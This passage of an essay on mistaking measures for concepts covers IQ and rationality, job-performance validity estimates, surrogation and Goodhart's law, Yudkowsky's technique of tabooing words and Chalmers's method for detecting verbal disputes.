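2. Anna has an IQ of 140, so she is highly intelligent.
3. So Anna makes good decisions.

"Intelligence" means the broad concept in line 1 but whatever earned Anna her score of 140 in line 2. Nobody has tested how well she makes decisions.

Stanovich would call the missing quality rationality. It means acting sensibly given one's goals and holding beliefs that fit the evidence, and psychologists have devised many tasks to measure it. Some test whether people ignore how common a thing is. Suppose that one person in a thousand has a disease, and that a test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5 per cent of healthy people. Among a thousand people, the one who is ill and about fifty who are well will test positive, so someone with a positive result has roughly a 2 per cent chance of having the disease. People often answer that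 such a person almost certainly has it. Other tasks check whether people change their choice when someone rewords the options, or whether they judge evidence for their own side less critically.

Scores on most of these tasks correlate with scores on intelligence tests, so line 3 has some support. Anna will probably do better than average on the disease problem. The correlation is much weaker for some tasks, and Stanovich singles out those that measure the habit of favouring one's own side. Anna's IQ of 140 is therefore little reason to expect her to be fair to her opponents in an argument. Stanovich thinks that people who are surprised when a clever person does something foolish have unknowingly assumed that intelligence and rationality go together.

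Stanovich would keep "intelligence" for the mental abilities that the tests measure, and use other words, such as rationality, wisdom and creativity, for everything else. Howard Gardner and Robert Sternberg have instead widened the word. Gardner, for example, counts skilful control of the body as "bodily-kinesthetic intelligence". Stanovich objects that the noun adds only prestige here. He also thinks that widening the word backfires, which is a plausible guess about how people respond to words. After a century of testing, most people associate "intelligence" with IQ, so making the word grander makes IQ seem grander too.

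The narrow meaning suits psychologists better than AI researchers. Legg and Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many environments, which is close to part of what Stanovich calls rationality. A highly intelligent agent that keeps making bad decisions is nearly a contradiction under their definition but common under his. Either usage can work, but someone who combines Legg and Hutter's definition with evidence from an IQ test repeats the argument about Anna.

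### What the scores predict

A measure can predict something without capturing the concept it is named after. Car insurers charge young drivers more because age predicts accidents, even though age isn't the same thing as careless driving. People who have learned to distrust these arguments sometimes overcorrect by concluding that because an IQ score isn't intelligence, it can't help predict how well someone will do at school or at work.

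IQ scores predict school performance fairly well. The American Psychological Association's task force put their correlation with school grades at about 0.5 in 1995. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* reports a steady correlation of 0.55 between the Danish conscription test and level of education. This is not very surprising, because Binet designed his test to pick out children who would struggle at school, and schooling itself may raise scores.

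Job performance is a harder test, and researchers disagree about the result. For more than twenty years the standard figure was a correlation of 0.51, which Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published in 1998. It came from studies in which the US Employment Service tested workers and asked their supervisors to rate them. The observed correlation in those studies was 0.28, and two corrections raised it to 0.51.

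The first correction allowed for error in the ratings. Two supervisors often disagree about the same worker, and this disagreement makes any correlation with the ratings smaller than it would be with a perfect measure of performance. Hunter assumed that the ratings had a reliability of 0.60, which means roughly that two supervisors' ratings would correlate at 0.60. The correction divides by the square root of the reliability:

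0.28 / √0.60 = 0.36

The second correction allowed for range restriction. Employers don't hire everyone who applies, so employees' scores may be less spread out than applicants' scores, and a narrower spread lowers the correlation. Hunter estimated that applicants' scores had been 1.5 times as spread out, which raised the correlation from 0.36 to 0.51.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, argue that the second correction was far too big. Most of the people in the studies already had their jobs when they took the test, and their employers had chosen them in some other way, such as by interview. Hiring of that kind narrows the spread of test scores only as far as the employer's method happens to agree with the test. If the two correlate at *r*, the spread of test scores among the people hired, as a fraction of the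 spread among applicants, is

√(1 − *r*²(1 − *s*²))

where *s* is the corresponding fraction for whatever the employer did select on. Suppose an employer hires the better half of the applicants at interview, which makes *s* about 0.60, and interview results correlate with test scores at 0.5. The spread of test scores is then still 0.92 of what it was. However choosy the employer is, it can't fall below √0.75, or 0.87, so the applicants' scores can't have been more than about 1.15 times as spread out. Hunter's figure of 1.5 would need a correlation of at least 0.8 between the test and the way employers had really hired people. The highest correlations of this kind that Sackett and his colleagues could find were around 0.5.

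They therefore dropped the second correction. They also pooled the American studies with two European analyses and included jobs of every level of complexity, whereas the 0.51 applied only to jobs of medium complexity. The new estimate was 0.31, so structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same questions, replaced intelligence tests at the top of the ranking. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) then used only data from this century and found 0.22.

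*Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* disputes the revision, arguing that correcting for range restriction is appropriate even when the people tested already have the job, and that the true figure is not much lower than psychologists had thought. Other critics complain that the new estimate rests on too many subjective decisions and should have taken the complexity of jobs into account. On job complexity, Sackett and his colleagues reply that the estimates for interviews and other methods also pool all kinds of jobs, so the comparison is only fair if the estimate for intelligence tests does the same. They also concede that some range restriction is likely. The true figure may therefore be somewhat above 0.31, but getting back to 0.51 seems to require a much closer match between tests and hiring methods than anyone has found.

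In practical terms, the dispute is about how much better than a coin toss the test is. Pick two workers at random and guess that the one with the higher score does the job better. If scores and performance both follow the bell curve, the chance of being right is

½ + arcsin(*r*) / π

with the arcsine in radians. That gives 67 per cent for a correlation of 0.51, 60 per cent for 0.31 and 57 per cent for 0.22. An employer who hires thousands of people can get a good deal of value out of odds like these. They are a poor basis for a firm opinion about one applicant.

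In most of the studies, "job performance" means a supervisor's rating, which is also a proxy for a concept. The correction for unreliability removes the effect of random disagreement between supervisors, but not the effect of a bias they share. If supervisors generally think better of people who talk well, and those people also score higher on the tests, part of the correlation comes from that bias rather than from how well people do the job.

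### Working for the number

The mistakes so far concern what people believe. Confusing a measure with a concept can also change what they do. Imagine a hotel manager who wants satisfied guests and judges her success by a short survey at checkout. She has money for either new mattresses or a friendlier front desk. The survey asks about the staff but not about the beds. She reasons that

1. the hotel's goal is to satisfy its guests,
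2. the survey score is guest satisfaction,
3. a friendlier front desk will raise the score more than new mattresses will,

and she spends the money on the front desk. If line 2 said that the score was a rough sign of satisfaction, she would have had to ask whether there was anything the survey missed, and a few tired guests could have told her.

Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, named this mistake "surrogation". They study management accounting, where firms turn a strategy into performance measures and often pay managers according to the results. Their explanation draws on the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick's work on attribute substitution, the tendency to replace a hard question with an easier one without noticing. For example, a manager trying to judge whether guests are satisfied might instead answer the easier question of whether the score went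 up.

Choi and his colleagues predicted that how a firm pays its managers would affect surrogation, the substitution of a measure for the goal it represents. In two experiments, they compared managers whose pay depended on a single measure of a strategic goal with managers whose pay depended on several measures of the same goal. Surrogation was more common with the single measure. A likely reason is that several measures, which sometimes conflict, make it harder to mistake any one of them for the goal. Writers on management now also advise firms to let the people who carry out a strategy help write it, and to tie pay less closely to the numbers.

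If that is the reason, IQ scores may be especially prone to surrogation. A reader who saw all the subtest scores might well notice that the candidate did well on verbal tasks and poorly on block puzzles, but most people hear only the total.

Surrogation is easy to confuse with Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart put forward in 1975 in connection with monetary policy. In its popular form, the law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose a selective school admits children by their scores on pattern puzzles. Parents buy books of practice puzzles, scores go up, and the test becomes a worse guide to how the children will do in class. This can happen without surrogation, because the parents may know that practice books don't make a child more intelligent and buy them to get their child a place.

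The hotel is an example of surrogation without Goodhart's law. Nobody has gamed the survey, and it still measures what guests think of the staff as well as it did before. The manager has forgotten that she wanted to know something else. Reminding her might fix this, but a reminder wouldn't change what the parents do, because they never mistook the score for intelligence and still have a reason to raise it. The school would have to change the test or give the score less weight in admissions.

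## How the taboo technique works

Writing an argument out line by line can show where a word changes its meaning, but people rarely do this unless they are already suspicious. Removing the word is often easier. Without "intelligent", the argument about Anna goes straight from her test score to her good decisions, so it is easy to see that a step is missing.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Taboo Your Words*, named the technique of tabooing a word after a party game. In Hasbro's Taboo, a player has to get a partner to guess the word on a card without saying that word or five others printed below it. For "baseball", the player might have to avoid "sport", "bat", "hit", "pitch" and "base". Yudkowsky's clue would be a contest in which people whack a thrown ball with a wooden cylinder and then run between four safe places. He admits that "It's what the Yankees play" would probably work faster, but that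 clue helps only a partner who already knows what the Yankees play. Two people in an argument can't count on having the same thing in mind, so they need to describe it, as the longer clue does.

### The steps

Yudkowsky's advice comes to five steps:

1. Stop using the word that causes the trouble.
2. Stop using its short synonyms.
3. Don't invent a new word to replace it.
4. Describe what people can observe from outside and how the thing works inside.
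5. If a word in the description causes trouble, ban that word too.

Suppose Priya tells her flatmate Marcus that the kitchen is clean, and he disagrees. If they ban only the word "clean", Priya can call the kitchen spotless, Marcus can call it filthy, and the argument continues. They have to ban the synonyms too, and there may be more of them than people expect. For an argument about free will, Yudkowsky would also ban "choose", "act", "decide", "determined" and "responsible", since a speaker could use any of them to bring the idea back without explaining it.

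Replacing the tabooed word with a new one would cause the same trouble. If Priya and Marcus agreed to discuss whether the kitchen was "guest-ready", each would soon apply it to whatever they used to call "clean". Yudkowsky warns against using any "single handle", even a new one.

Without the tabooed word, they have to describe the kitchen itself. Priya says that she has washed the dishes and put everything away. Marcus says that he cut up a raw chicken on the worktop and nobody has scrubbed it since. They may well believe each other. Marcus might add that bacteria from the chicken could get into the salad, which is a claim about a mechanism. Yudkowsky asks for mechanisms as well as observations, presumably because two things can look alike and work differently, just as a worktop with bacteria on it looks the same as one without.

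The two people can stop tabooing words once neither has trouble with the words they are using. They don't have to give up every word, and can keep "chicken", for example.

### What can happen when the word goes

Yudkowsky's main example is the old puzzle of whether a tree that falls in a deserted forest makes a sound. Albert says it does and Barry says it doesn't. They use different rules to decide what counts as a sound, which Yudkowsky calls membership tests. Albert's test is whether an event generates acoustic vibrations, and Barry's is whether it generates auditory experiences. Once they stop saying "sound", Albert says that the tree generates vibrations, Barry says that it generates no auditory experiences, and they no longer disagree because each can accept the other's claim. They would both expect a tape recorder in the forest to pick up a crash, and neither would expect to find anyone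 who had heard it.

If "acoustic vibrations" caused trouble in turn, Yudkowsky would replace it with "pressure waves in a material medium". If "wave" caused trouble, he would replace that with the wave equation. For sound that travels in one direction, it is

∂²*p*/∂*t*² = *c*² ∂²*p*/∂*x*²

where *p* is how far the air pressure at place *x* and time *t* differs from normal, and *c* is the speed of sound.

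Barry's side is harder to restate. Yudkowsky suggests replacing "auditory experience" with a form of processing in the human brain that takes in a changing mix of frequencies. If the brain has to be human, a deer hearing the tree wouldn't count, an issue nobody had raised. The replacement also treats an experience as a kind of processing, and some philosophers would object to that. Another round of taboo can therefore raise new disputes even when it settles the original one.

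In another example, Albert and Barry are talking about Socrates and a cup of hemlock. Albert calls a person "human" if they would die after drinking hemlock, and Barry calls a person "human" if they would survive it. If both say that Socrates is human, they will seem to agree. Without the word, Albert has to say that Socrates will die if he drinks the hemlock, and Barry that he will survive. They expect different things to happen whatever words they use, and they can settle the disagreement by watching whether Socrates survives.

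Whole groups can agree in this empty way. Yudkowsky imagined, but didn't carry out, a survey asking a gathering of self-styled futurists whether there would be Artificial Intelligence within thirty years. He guessed that at least half would say yes and congratulate themselves on their consensus. He would then forbid the term, along with words like "computers" and "think", and ask them to describe what they expected to see. One might describe a machine that passes university exams, and another a machine that can run a household and raise the children. Yudkowsky expected "quite a conflict of expectations", and he referred his readers to Shane Legg's collection of definitions of intelligence. A false consensus may be the most useful thing the technique can expose, because people who think they agree, unlike people who disagree, have no reason to ask what the others mean.

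Yudkowsky thought that people would sometimes find they had nothing to say. He proposed banning "God" and asking religious people what they believe in, or banning "faith" and asking them why they believe it. He predicted that most of them wouldn't be able to answer, because they were professing a belief rather than describing one. He gives no evidence for this harsh explanation, and a person who can't put a belief into other words may still hold it.

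### Why not define the word?

Yudkowsky expects that if Albert and Barry disagreed about free will, most philosophers would tell them to define the term, and that both would happily do so at great length. He would instead ask them to describe what people have or lack without using the term.

A day earlier, in an essay called "Empty Labels", he had discussed a famous argument: all humans are mortal, Socrates is human, therefore Socrates is mortal. Suppose that "human" means a mortal, featherless biped. With the definition in place of the word, the argument becomes:

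1. All mortal, featherless bipeds are mortal.
2. Socrates is a mortal, featherless biped.
3. So Socrates is mortal.

Anyone unsure whether Socrates is mortal must also be unsure about line 2, so the argument can't settle the question. This is hard to see in the original version because people can recognise a human being without checking whether he is mortal.

The definition was useful here, but only because Yudkowsky substituted it for the word. Albert's "acoustic vibrations" would also be a good definition of "sound". Defining a word is therefore closer to tabooing it than Yudkowsky makes it seem. The main difference is that Albert and Barry can go on to argue about whose definition is correct, perhaps with the help of a dictionary, only if they are still using the word.

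Yudkowsky thinks tabooing a word works "way way better" than asking for definitions, though it takes more effort. He had practised the technique for years, but he reports no comparison of the two methods.

*Taboo Your Words* belongs to *A Human's Guide to Words*, a series of essays about how words mislead people. The next essay, "Replace the Symbol with the Substance", appeared the following day, and in March Yudkowsky published a list of thirty-seven ways that words can be wrong. LessWrong members made a habit of the technique, and one can ask another to restate a claim with a certain word tabooed. The LessWrong Wiki's *Rationalist taboo* compares it to what philosophers call "unpacking", or expanding a doubtful term into its component ideas rather than substituting a synonym.

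Much of the technique is old. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), the philosopher John Locke described a meeting of learned physicians who were debating whether any "liquor" passes through the nerves. Locke asked them to first establish what they meant by "liquor". They found that each meant something different, and that they hardly disagreed about whether some fine fluid ran through the nerves. They still couldn't easily agree on whether to call it a liquor, but decided this wasn't worth arguing about.

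Alfred Korzybski, the Polish-American engineer who founded the general semantics movement in the 1930s, advised people to attach numbers and dates to their words so that they wouldn't treat chair₁ and chair₂, or a man in 1920 and the same man in 1933, as identical. The Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess recommended "precization", replacing a statement with one that rules out some of its possible meanings and adds no new ones. Doing this to a claim about knowledge might produce several claims, about knowledge₁, knowledge₂ and so on. Korzybski and Naess let people keep the word, whereas Yudkowsky's technique bans it, as does David Chalmers's "method of elimination", a test for verbal disputes that he published in 2011.

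### Hidden differences in meaning

Tabooing a word is worth the effort only if people often fail to notice that they mean different things by it, because people who notice can ask each other what they mean.

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, looked for unnoticed differences in what people mean by words as ordinary as "finch". They recruited 1,799 people online and asked half of them about animals and half about American politicians. Each participant got one target, such as a finch, and saw every possible pair of the nine other animals or politicians. For each pair, such as a whale and a penguin, the participant chose the one more similar to the target. Every question came up twice, and each time participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them.

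Participants gave the same answer both times in 88 per cent of cases, so they weren't choosing at random. The figure for agreement between different people was 50 per cent, which Marti and colleagues take to mean that two strangers are as likely to disagree as to agree. This second figure is hard to interpret, because two people who tossed coins would also agree half the time. When about ninety people choose between two options, nearly half of all pairs agree even if the answers split evenly. The figure was as low as 33 per cent for some words, so it can't be a simple rate of agreement.

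The better evidence comes from a statistical model that grouped participants who gave similar answers. The model allowed for individuals answering inconsistently, and it added a group only if this improved its predictions enough to justify the extra complexity. The analysis produced 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. Two people picked at random had a 14 to 70 per cent chance of being in the same group, depending on the animal, and a 13 to 33 per cent chance, depending on the politician.

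Marti and colleagues then estimated how many concepts their sample had missed, with a method that ecologists use to count species. A naturalist who keeps catching beetles of kinds she has seen only once should expect to find more kinds. In its basic form, the estimate of the number missed is about

*f*₁² / (2*f*₂)

where *f*₁ is the number of groups with one member and *f*₂ the number with two. If ninety people formed ten groups, four of them with one member and two with two, the formula would add 4²/(2 × 2), or four, for a total of fourteen. A refined version of this formula gave totals of up to about fifty concepts for a single word.

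The exact counts depend on the model's assumptions. For example, those assumptions imply about five groups among ninety people before any answers are included. A second experiment with a different task gave similar results, though it relied on the same model. A thousand new participants answered yes or no to questions such as "Is a finch smart?", with 105 adjectives for each animal or politician. The analysis produced estimates of 6 to 11 groups for each animal and 6 to 16 for each politician. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but participants disagreed about whether seals are graceful. Marti and colleagues concede that some participants may have disagreed about the meaning of "graceful" rather than about seals.

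A bigger difficulty with using these results to support taboo is that two birdwatchers could disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin and still pick out exactly the same birds as finches. They would never have an argument like Albert and Barry's, because they would always apply the word to the same things.

Martí, Piantadosi and Kidd (2019), in *Same Words, Same Context, Different Meanings*, asked 104 people whether words applied to particular cases, such as whether a 17-year-old is an adult or a child, or whether stealing a thief's stolen property is justice or injustice. Half the participants judged political words such as "freedom", and half judged common ones such as "friend". After the researchers dropped eleven participants who answered carelessly, the rest gave the same answer to a reworded question 86 per cent of the time. The researchers estimated that there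 were about five concepts for each word, and the concepts varied no more for political words than for common ones.

Martí and colleagues chose borderline cases on purpose, so their result is closer to a maximum than to an average. Nearly everyone would call a seven-year-old a child, for example. But people seldom argue about such clear cases, and a technique for resolving arguments has to work on the cases that cause them.

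People might also give different answers about a borderline case because they have the same concept and are equally unsure how to apply it. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Two paths to variation in semantic judgments* that the same person's answers should then vary too, and Martí's participants were mostly consistent. Liu and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations with cartoon faces. They had 253 people adjust the eyes, mouth and other features to make a face as happy, as sad or as ambiguous as possible, then asked 684 others to rate the emotions in those faces. As expected, the raters disagreed most about whether a face was positive or negative when it was ambiguous. But they disagreed more about how happy the happy faces looked than about how happy the ambiguous ones looked, which uncertainty about borderline cases can't easily explain.

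Sometimes people differ only slightly in what they mean by a word. Verheyen and Storms (2013), in *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity*, studied eight everyday categories and found that, for most of them, subgroups of people used different criteria for what belongs. The criteria overlapped a good deal, and the subgroups differed mainly in which aspect of the category they emphasised. These differences are probably easier to miss than the one between Albert and Barry, because people who nearly agree can talk for a long time before they reach a case they disagree about.

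The strongest support for Yudkowsky's assumption comes from the participants' guesses about one another. In the 2023 study, people tended to guess that about two-thirds of others would agree with them, whether the true share was 80 per cent or close to zero. They guessed higher only for questions on which nearly everyone agreed. The 2019 study found the same overconfidence. Someone who expects most people to share her meaning has little reason to ask about it. But the participants never met the people they were guessing about, and in a conversation a puzzled look might have alerted them that others meant something different.

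### Having to explain

Yudkowsky also assumes that people who have to do without a word will discover gaps in their thinking. The best-known evidence for something like this comes from an experiment that Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood how 48 things work, including zips and can openers. They wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, tried to answer a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, their ratings were lower.

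Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. It was greater for mechanisms than for facts such as the names of capital cities, for film plots, or for procedures such as cooking pasta. One possible cause, according to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026), is that people feel they know whatever they can easily look up, for instance with a search engine or an AI.

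Another possible cause is a difference in meaning. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024) points out that "How does this work?" can be about how to use a thing or about how its parts interact. A man who asks it while trying to connect his phone to a speaker doesn't want to hear about radio waves. Some of Rozenblit and Keil's participants may have rated how well they could use a zip, and learned only later that the researchers were asking about the teeth and the slider. If so, they weren't entirely wrong about their own knowledge, and their ratings fell partly because they found out what the question meant.

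Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013), in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, tried the same thing with politics. They asked 198 Americans about six policies, including a flat tax and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. Participants rated how well they understood each policy, explained how two of them would work, and rated their understanding again. The average rating fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale.

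The participants' opinions also became more moderate. Fernbach and colleagues measured extremity as the distance from the middle of a seven-point scale, from 0 to 3. Among those who gave their opinions before and after explaining, average extremity fell from 1.41 to 1.28. People might have backed down only because they were embarrassed by a poor explanation, so another group gave their opinions only after explaining, and their average was 1.19. The changes were small, but they came from a few minutes of writing.

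A second experiment, with 112 people in the analysis, compared explaining how a policy works with listing reasons for one's opinion of it. Listing reasons didn't make opinions more moderate, and it reduced people's confidence in their understanding less than explaining did. Fernbach and colleagues suggest that giving a reason doesn't take much knowledge, because it can appeal to a value or to something one has heard. In a third experiment, participants could give a 20-cent bonus to a campaign group. Among those with the strongest opinions, people who had explained how a policy works were less likely to donate than people who had listed reasons.

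Other researchers have since failed to reproduce the effect on opinions. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, ran two preregistered repeats of the second experiment, with 306 and 405 people, and one of the third, with 343. Participants again felt they understood the policies less well after explaining them, but their opinions were just as extreme as before. Walker, Zhang and Cheng (2024), in *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism*, studied 5,139 people in Hong Kong, using more controversial policies, and found that opinions were more extreme when people had to spell out their understanding. Voelkel, Brandt and Colombo (2018), in *I Know That I Know Nothing*, tested whether people who had noticed the limits of their own understanding would be less prejudiced against those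 with different views, and found no support for this in a first experiment with 296 people.

This does limited damage to Yudkowsky's technique, which depends on people noticing what they can't explain, not on their becoming more moderate. People still noticed the gaps in their explanations in Crawford and Ruscio's much larger samples. Albert and Barry can find out that they disagree about the hemlock and go on disagreeing just as firmly. So tabooing a word probably won't calm a political argument.

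Crawford and Ruscio also confirmed an older finding that people who justify a belief come to hold it more strongly. This makes it risky to ban a word and then ask people why they hold their beliefs, as Yudkowsky suggested with "faith". His other question, about what they expect to see, is probably safer because nobody can answer it with a general principle.

These experiments make it plausible that people overlook differences in meaning and overestimate what they could explain. But none of them banned a word, so they don't test Yudkowsky's claim that taboo works better than asking for definitions. Researchers could test it fairly simply by finding pairs of people who disagree about whether a particular program is intelligent, then asking half the pairs to define "intelligent" and the other half to discuss the program without the word. Each person would then predict what their partner would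 say about several new programs. If Yudkowsky is right, the pairs who avoided the word should make better predictions.

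## Telling a verbal dispute from a real one

People who taboo a word usually just want to continue their conversation. A philosopher may also want to know whether they were arguing about anything besides the word. The standard example comes from the American philosopher William James, whose companions on a camping trip argued fiercely about a squirrel.

The campers had imagined a squirrel clinging to a tree trunk and a man on the opposite side who wants to see it. The man runs round the tree, but the squirrel moves just as fast and always keeps the trunk between them. The man goes round the tree, and the squirrel is on the tree, but the campers disagreed about whether he goes round the squirrel. They were evenly split and wanted James to break the tie.

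James recounts his answer in *What Pragmatism Means*, a lecture he published in 1907. If going round the squirrel means being north of it, then east, south, west and north again, the man goes round it. If it means being in front of the squirrel, then to its right, behind it, to its left and in front again, he doesn't, because the squirrel keeps its belly towards him the whole time. Most of the campers thought this settled the matter, but one or two called it a "shuffling evasion" and said they meant "round" in plain English.

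James used the squirrel story to illustrate his general rule that a dispute is idle if it would make no practical difference to anyone which side was right. In *Verbal Disputes*, David Chalmers starts from the same story and tries to define verbal disputes and find a way to detect them.

### What makes a dispute verbal

The two sides in the squirrel dispute seem to mean different things by the same sentence. One side claims that the man passes to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel. The other denies that he passes its front, sides and back. Both are right, so they don't contradict each other. Chalmers calls this kind of dispute narrowly verbal.

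He thinks this explanation leaves out too many cases. Suppose both sides use "go round" to mean whatever English speakers generally mean by it, and most of them judge it by compass directions. Then the two sides contradict each other about the same thing, and the campers who say no are wrong, but only about what the English phrase means. Everyone still agrees on how the man and the squirrel move, and a good dictionary could settle the argument.

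*Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* (Cohnitz, 2020) quotes a more lifelike case from *Verbal Disputes and Substantiveness* (Balcerak Jackson, 2014). Fozzy, an American, says more than seven billion people live on earth. Guido, a German who speaks English, says there are far fewer. The German word *Billion* means a million million, and Guido assumes the English word does too. He intends to speak ordinary English, so he does contradict Fozzy, and he is wrong. Yet if they each wrote the world's population in figures, they would write about the same number.

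Chalmers therefore calls a dispute over a sentence broadly verbal when the two sides disagree about the meaning of some expression in it and the dispute arises wholly in virtue of that disagreement. If only part of the dispute arises this way, he calls it partly verbal. "In virtue of" has to mean more than "because of". If the argument about "go round" left two campers hating each other, and they then argued about the washing-up out of spite, the second argument wouldn't be verbal, even though the first one led to it.

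Whether a dispute is verbal depends on the people as well as the sentence. If two campers disagree over "The man goes round the squirrel" because one of them thinks the animal is a mouse, their dispute is real. People can also have a verbal dispute without being able to define the word. Ishmael, the narrator of *Moby-Dick*, insists that the whale is a fish, though he accepts the biologist Linnaeus's point that whales have lungs and warm blood. He and Linnaeus seem to differ only over how to use "fish", even if neither could say exactly what he means by it.

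A critic might reply that the campers who defer to common usage disagree about a fact, namely what it is to go round something, so their dispute isn't verbal in any sense. In a revised version of the article, *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress*, Chalmers offers to call such cases "schmerbal disputes" instead, and they would be just as pointless under that name.

### The method of elimination

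It can be hard to find out whether two people disagree about what a word means, because people often can't say what they mean by it. Chalmers's method of elimination doesn't require them to define the word. Suppose they disagree about a sentence S, possibly because they mean different things by a term T.

1. Bar the use of T.
2. Look for a sentence S′, without T, over which the two people still disagree non-verbally, and where this disagreement is part of their dispute over S.
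3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute over S is not wholly verbal, or at least there is a real dispute close by. If there is none, the dispute is wholly verbal, unless the language has run out of words for stating it.

As with Yudkowsky's technique, barring obvious synonyms saves time, as does repeating the procedure if S′ contains another doubtful word. The main difference is that Chalmers also wants to determine whether the original dispute was verbal.

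If two people disagree about whether Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone when he killed President Kennedy, their dispute is about more than the word "alone", because they can drop the word and still disagree about whether anyone helped him with his plan. But if they disagree about whether Pluto is a planet and agree about its size, shape and orbit, they may find that they have nothing left to dispute once they drop the word "planet".

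The phrase "part of" is there because people who disagree about Pluto may also disagree about football, and agreeing about football wouldn't settle anything about Pluto. By Chalmers's rough test, S′ is part of the dispute over S if agreeing that S′ is true would lead the two people to agree that S is true, and agreeing that S′ is false would lead them to agree that S is false. For example, agreeing on whether Oswald had help would settle whether he acted alone.

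Chalmers also doesn't count a disagreement as part of the original dispute if settling it would help only by settling how to use a word. For example, people who argue about whether Pluto is a planet may disagree about whether astronomers should respect tradition in their choice of words. Settling that might well settle whether to call Pluto a planet, but only by settling how to use "planet". If such disagreements counted, almost any argument about a word would pass as an argument about something else.

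The method can give different results for different people on the same topic. A compatibilist holds that people could have free will even if determinism were true (roughly, if the past and the laws of nature fixed everything that happens). An incompatibilist denies this. If they stop using the term "free will", they may find that they disagree about whether people in such a world would be morally responsible for what they do. That suggests a real dispute, though they might want to bar "responsible" next. Another pair may agree that people would be responsible to some degree, but not enough to deserve retributive punishment. Their dispute was probably about whether the term "free will" implies enough responsibility to deserve it.

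Chalmers suggests that the philosopher P. F. Strawson and his son Galen may have had the first kind of disagreement about free will, and that J. J. C. Smart and Derk Pereboom may have had the second. Whether the free will debate is verbal may therefore depend on who is debating.

### Freedom with subscripts

Chalmers has a special version of the method, which he calls the subscript gambit, for disputes over questions such as "What is freedom?" or "What is knowledge?". One person says freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and the other says it is the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. They stop using "freedom" and call the first ability freedom₁ and the second freedom₂. A gambler who bets because he wants to has freedom₁, but he may lack freedom₂ if his genes and upbringing made him want to bet.

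The two people then ask whether they disagree about either ability. One may hold that nobody is morally responsible without freedom₂, while the other thinks freedom₁ is enough. If so, they have found a clearer version of their dispute. Or they may agree that freedom₁ brings a weaker kind of responsibility, and that freedom₂ would be more valuable but freedom₁ is still worth something. In that case, they were arguing only about which ability should get the name.

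Yudkowsky warned against replacing a banned word with a new one, and the subscripts seem to do that. They are safer than "guest-ready" was for Priya and Marcus's kitchen, because each has a stated meaning that neither person may stretch. But the stated meaning can itself contain a word that people dispute. If two people disagree about whether a smoker who wishes she didn't crave cigarettes is doing "what she wants" when she lights one, they will have to spell out what they mean by "wants" as well.

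### Which one is really X?

Some people will agree on everything about freedom₁ and freedom₂ and still insist that they disagree about which is really freedom. James's campers did much the same when they insisted on the plain English sense of "round". Chalmers finds it hard to see what such people could still be disagreeing about. They might want to know how their community uses the word, which linguists and sociologists can find out, or which ability best fits the ordinary concept of freedom, which is a question for psychologists. Neither answer would tell them anything new about the two abilities.

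One could object that truth is worth having for its own sake, and that "Freedom is freedom₁", if true, tells us about freedom and not just about a word. Chalmers replies that anyone who knows all about how the man and the squirrel move, and how people use "go round", already knows everything important. He thinks it would be "fetishistic" to place much value on a further belief about whether the man goes round the squirrel. This is partly a judgement about what is worth knowing, and an opponent could reject it.

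His better argument compares two cases. If someone offered a prize that paid out only if the man goes round the squirrel, the answer would matter, but the campers could still find it by studying how people use the phrase. Laws and contracts can make the meaning of a phrase matter in the same way, with more serious consequences. The exact position of a single particle normally matters to no one. It would matter if the path of an asteroid heading for the earth depended on it, but studying language would not help anyone find it. Whether a dispute is verbal is therefore a separate question from whether it is trivial.

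Where the word doesn't matter in this way, Chalmers advises people to ask what they want X to do instead of what X is. A biologist might use "gene" for whatever parents pass on to their offspring, or for whatever codes for a protein. These definitions cover different stretches of DNA, because some inherited stretches code for no protein. The biologist can say which stretches fit each definition without deciding which are really genes. Chalmers expects that most disputed philosophical words could likewise refer to several useful, closely related concepts, with no strong reason to reserve the word for one of them.

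Chalmers allows that working out a better definition can be worthwhile. Mathematicians made real progress when they worked out exactly what a limit is, because they needed a concept that could define continuous functions and derivatives, and they found one. But people may also differ in how they use the words that describe what a concept is needed for. His answer is to repeat the process on those words, in the hope of eventually reaching words that nobody disputes.

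### When the words run out

The exception in the third step covers what Chalmers calls vocabulary exhaustion. If a language's only adjective were "tall", two people barred from using that word could not say anything about anyone's height, though they could still have a real disagreement about it.

Tabooing words can leave people unable to state a real disagreement. Suppose Nadia is deciding whether to lie to spare a friend's feelings. One adviser, a Kantian, thinks an act is right only if it respects certain duties, and that lying breaks one of them. The other, a consequentialist, thinks an act is right if it has the best results, and that this lie would. Without using the word "right", they can agree that the lie would break a duty and have the best results. They still disagree about whether Nadia ought to tell it, but they can't state that disagreement if they also taboo "ought", "should"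 and every other moral word.

Their dispute would count as wholly verbal if the third step had no exception, and Chalmers thinks that would be the wrong result. He calls it a bedrock dispute, a real dispute involving a concept so basic that nobody can state what is at issue in more basic terms. He would say the same of some disputes about whether mice are conscious. People who bar "conscious" can ask whether mice have experiences, or whether there is something it is like to be a mouse, but these questions barely differ from the original one.

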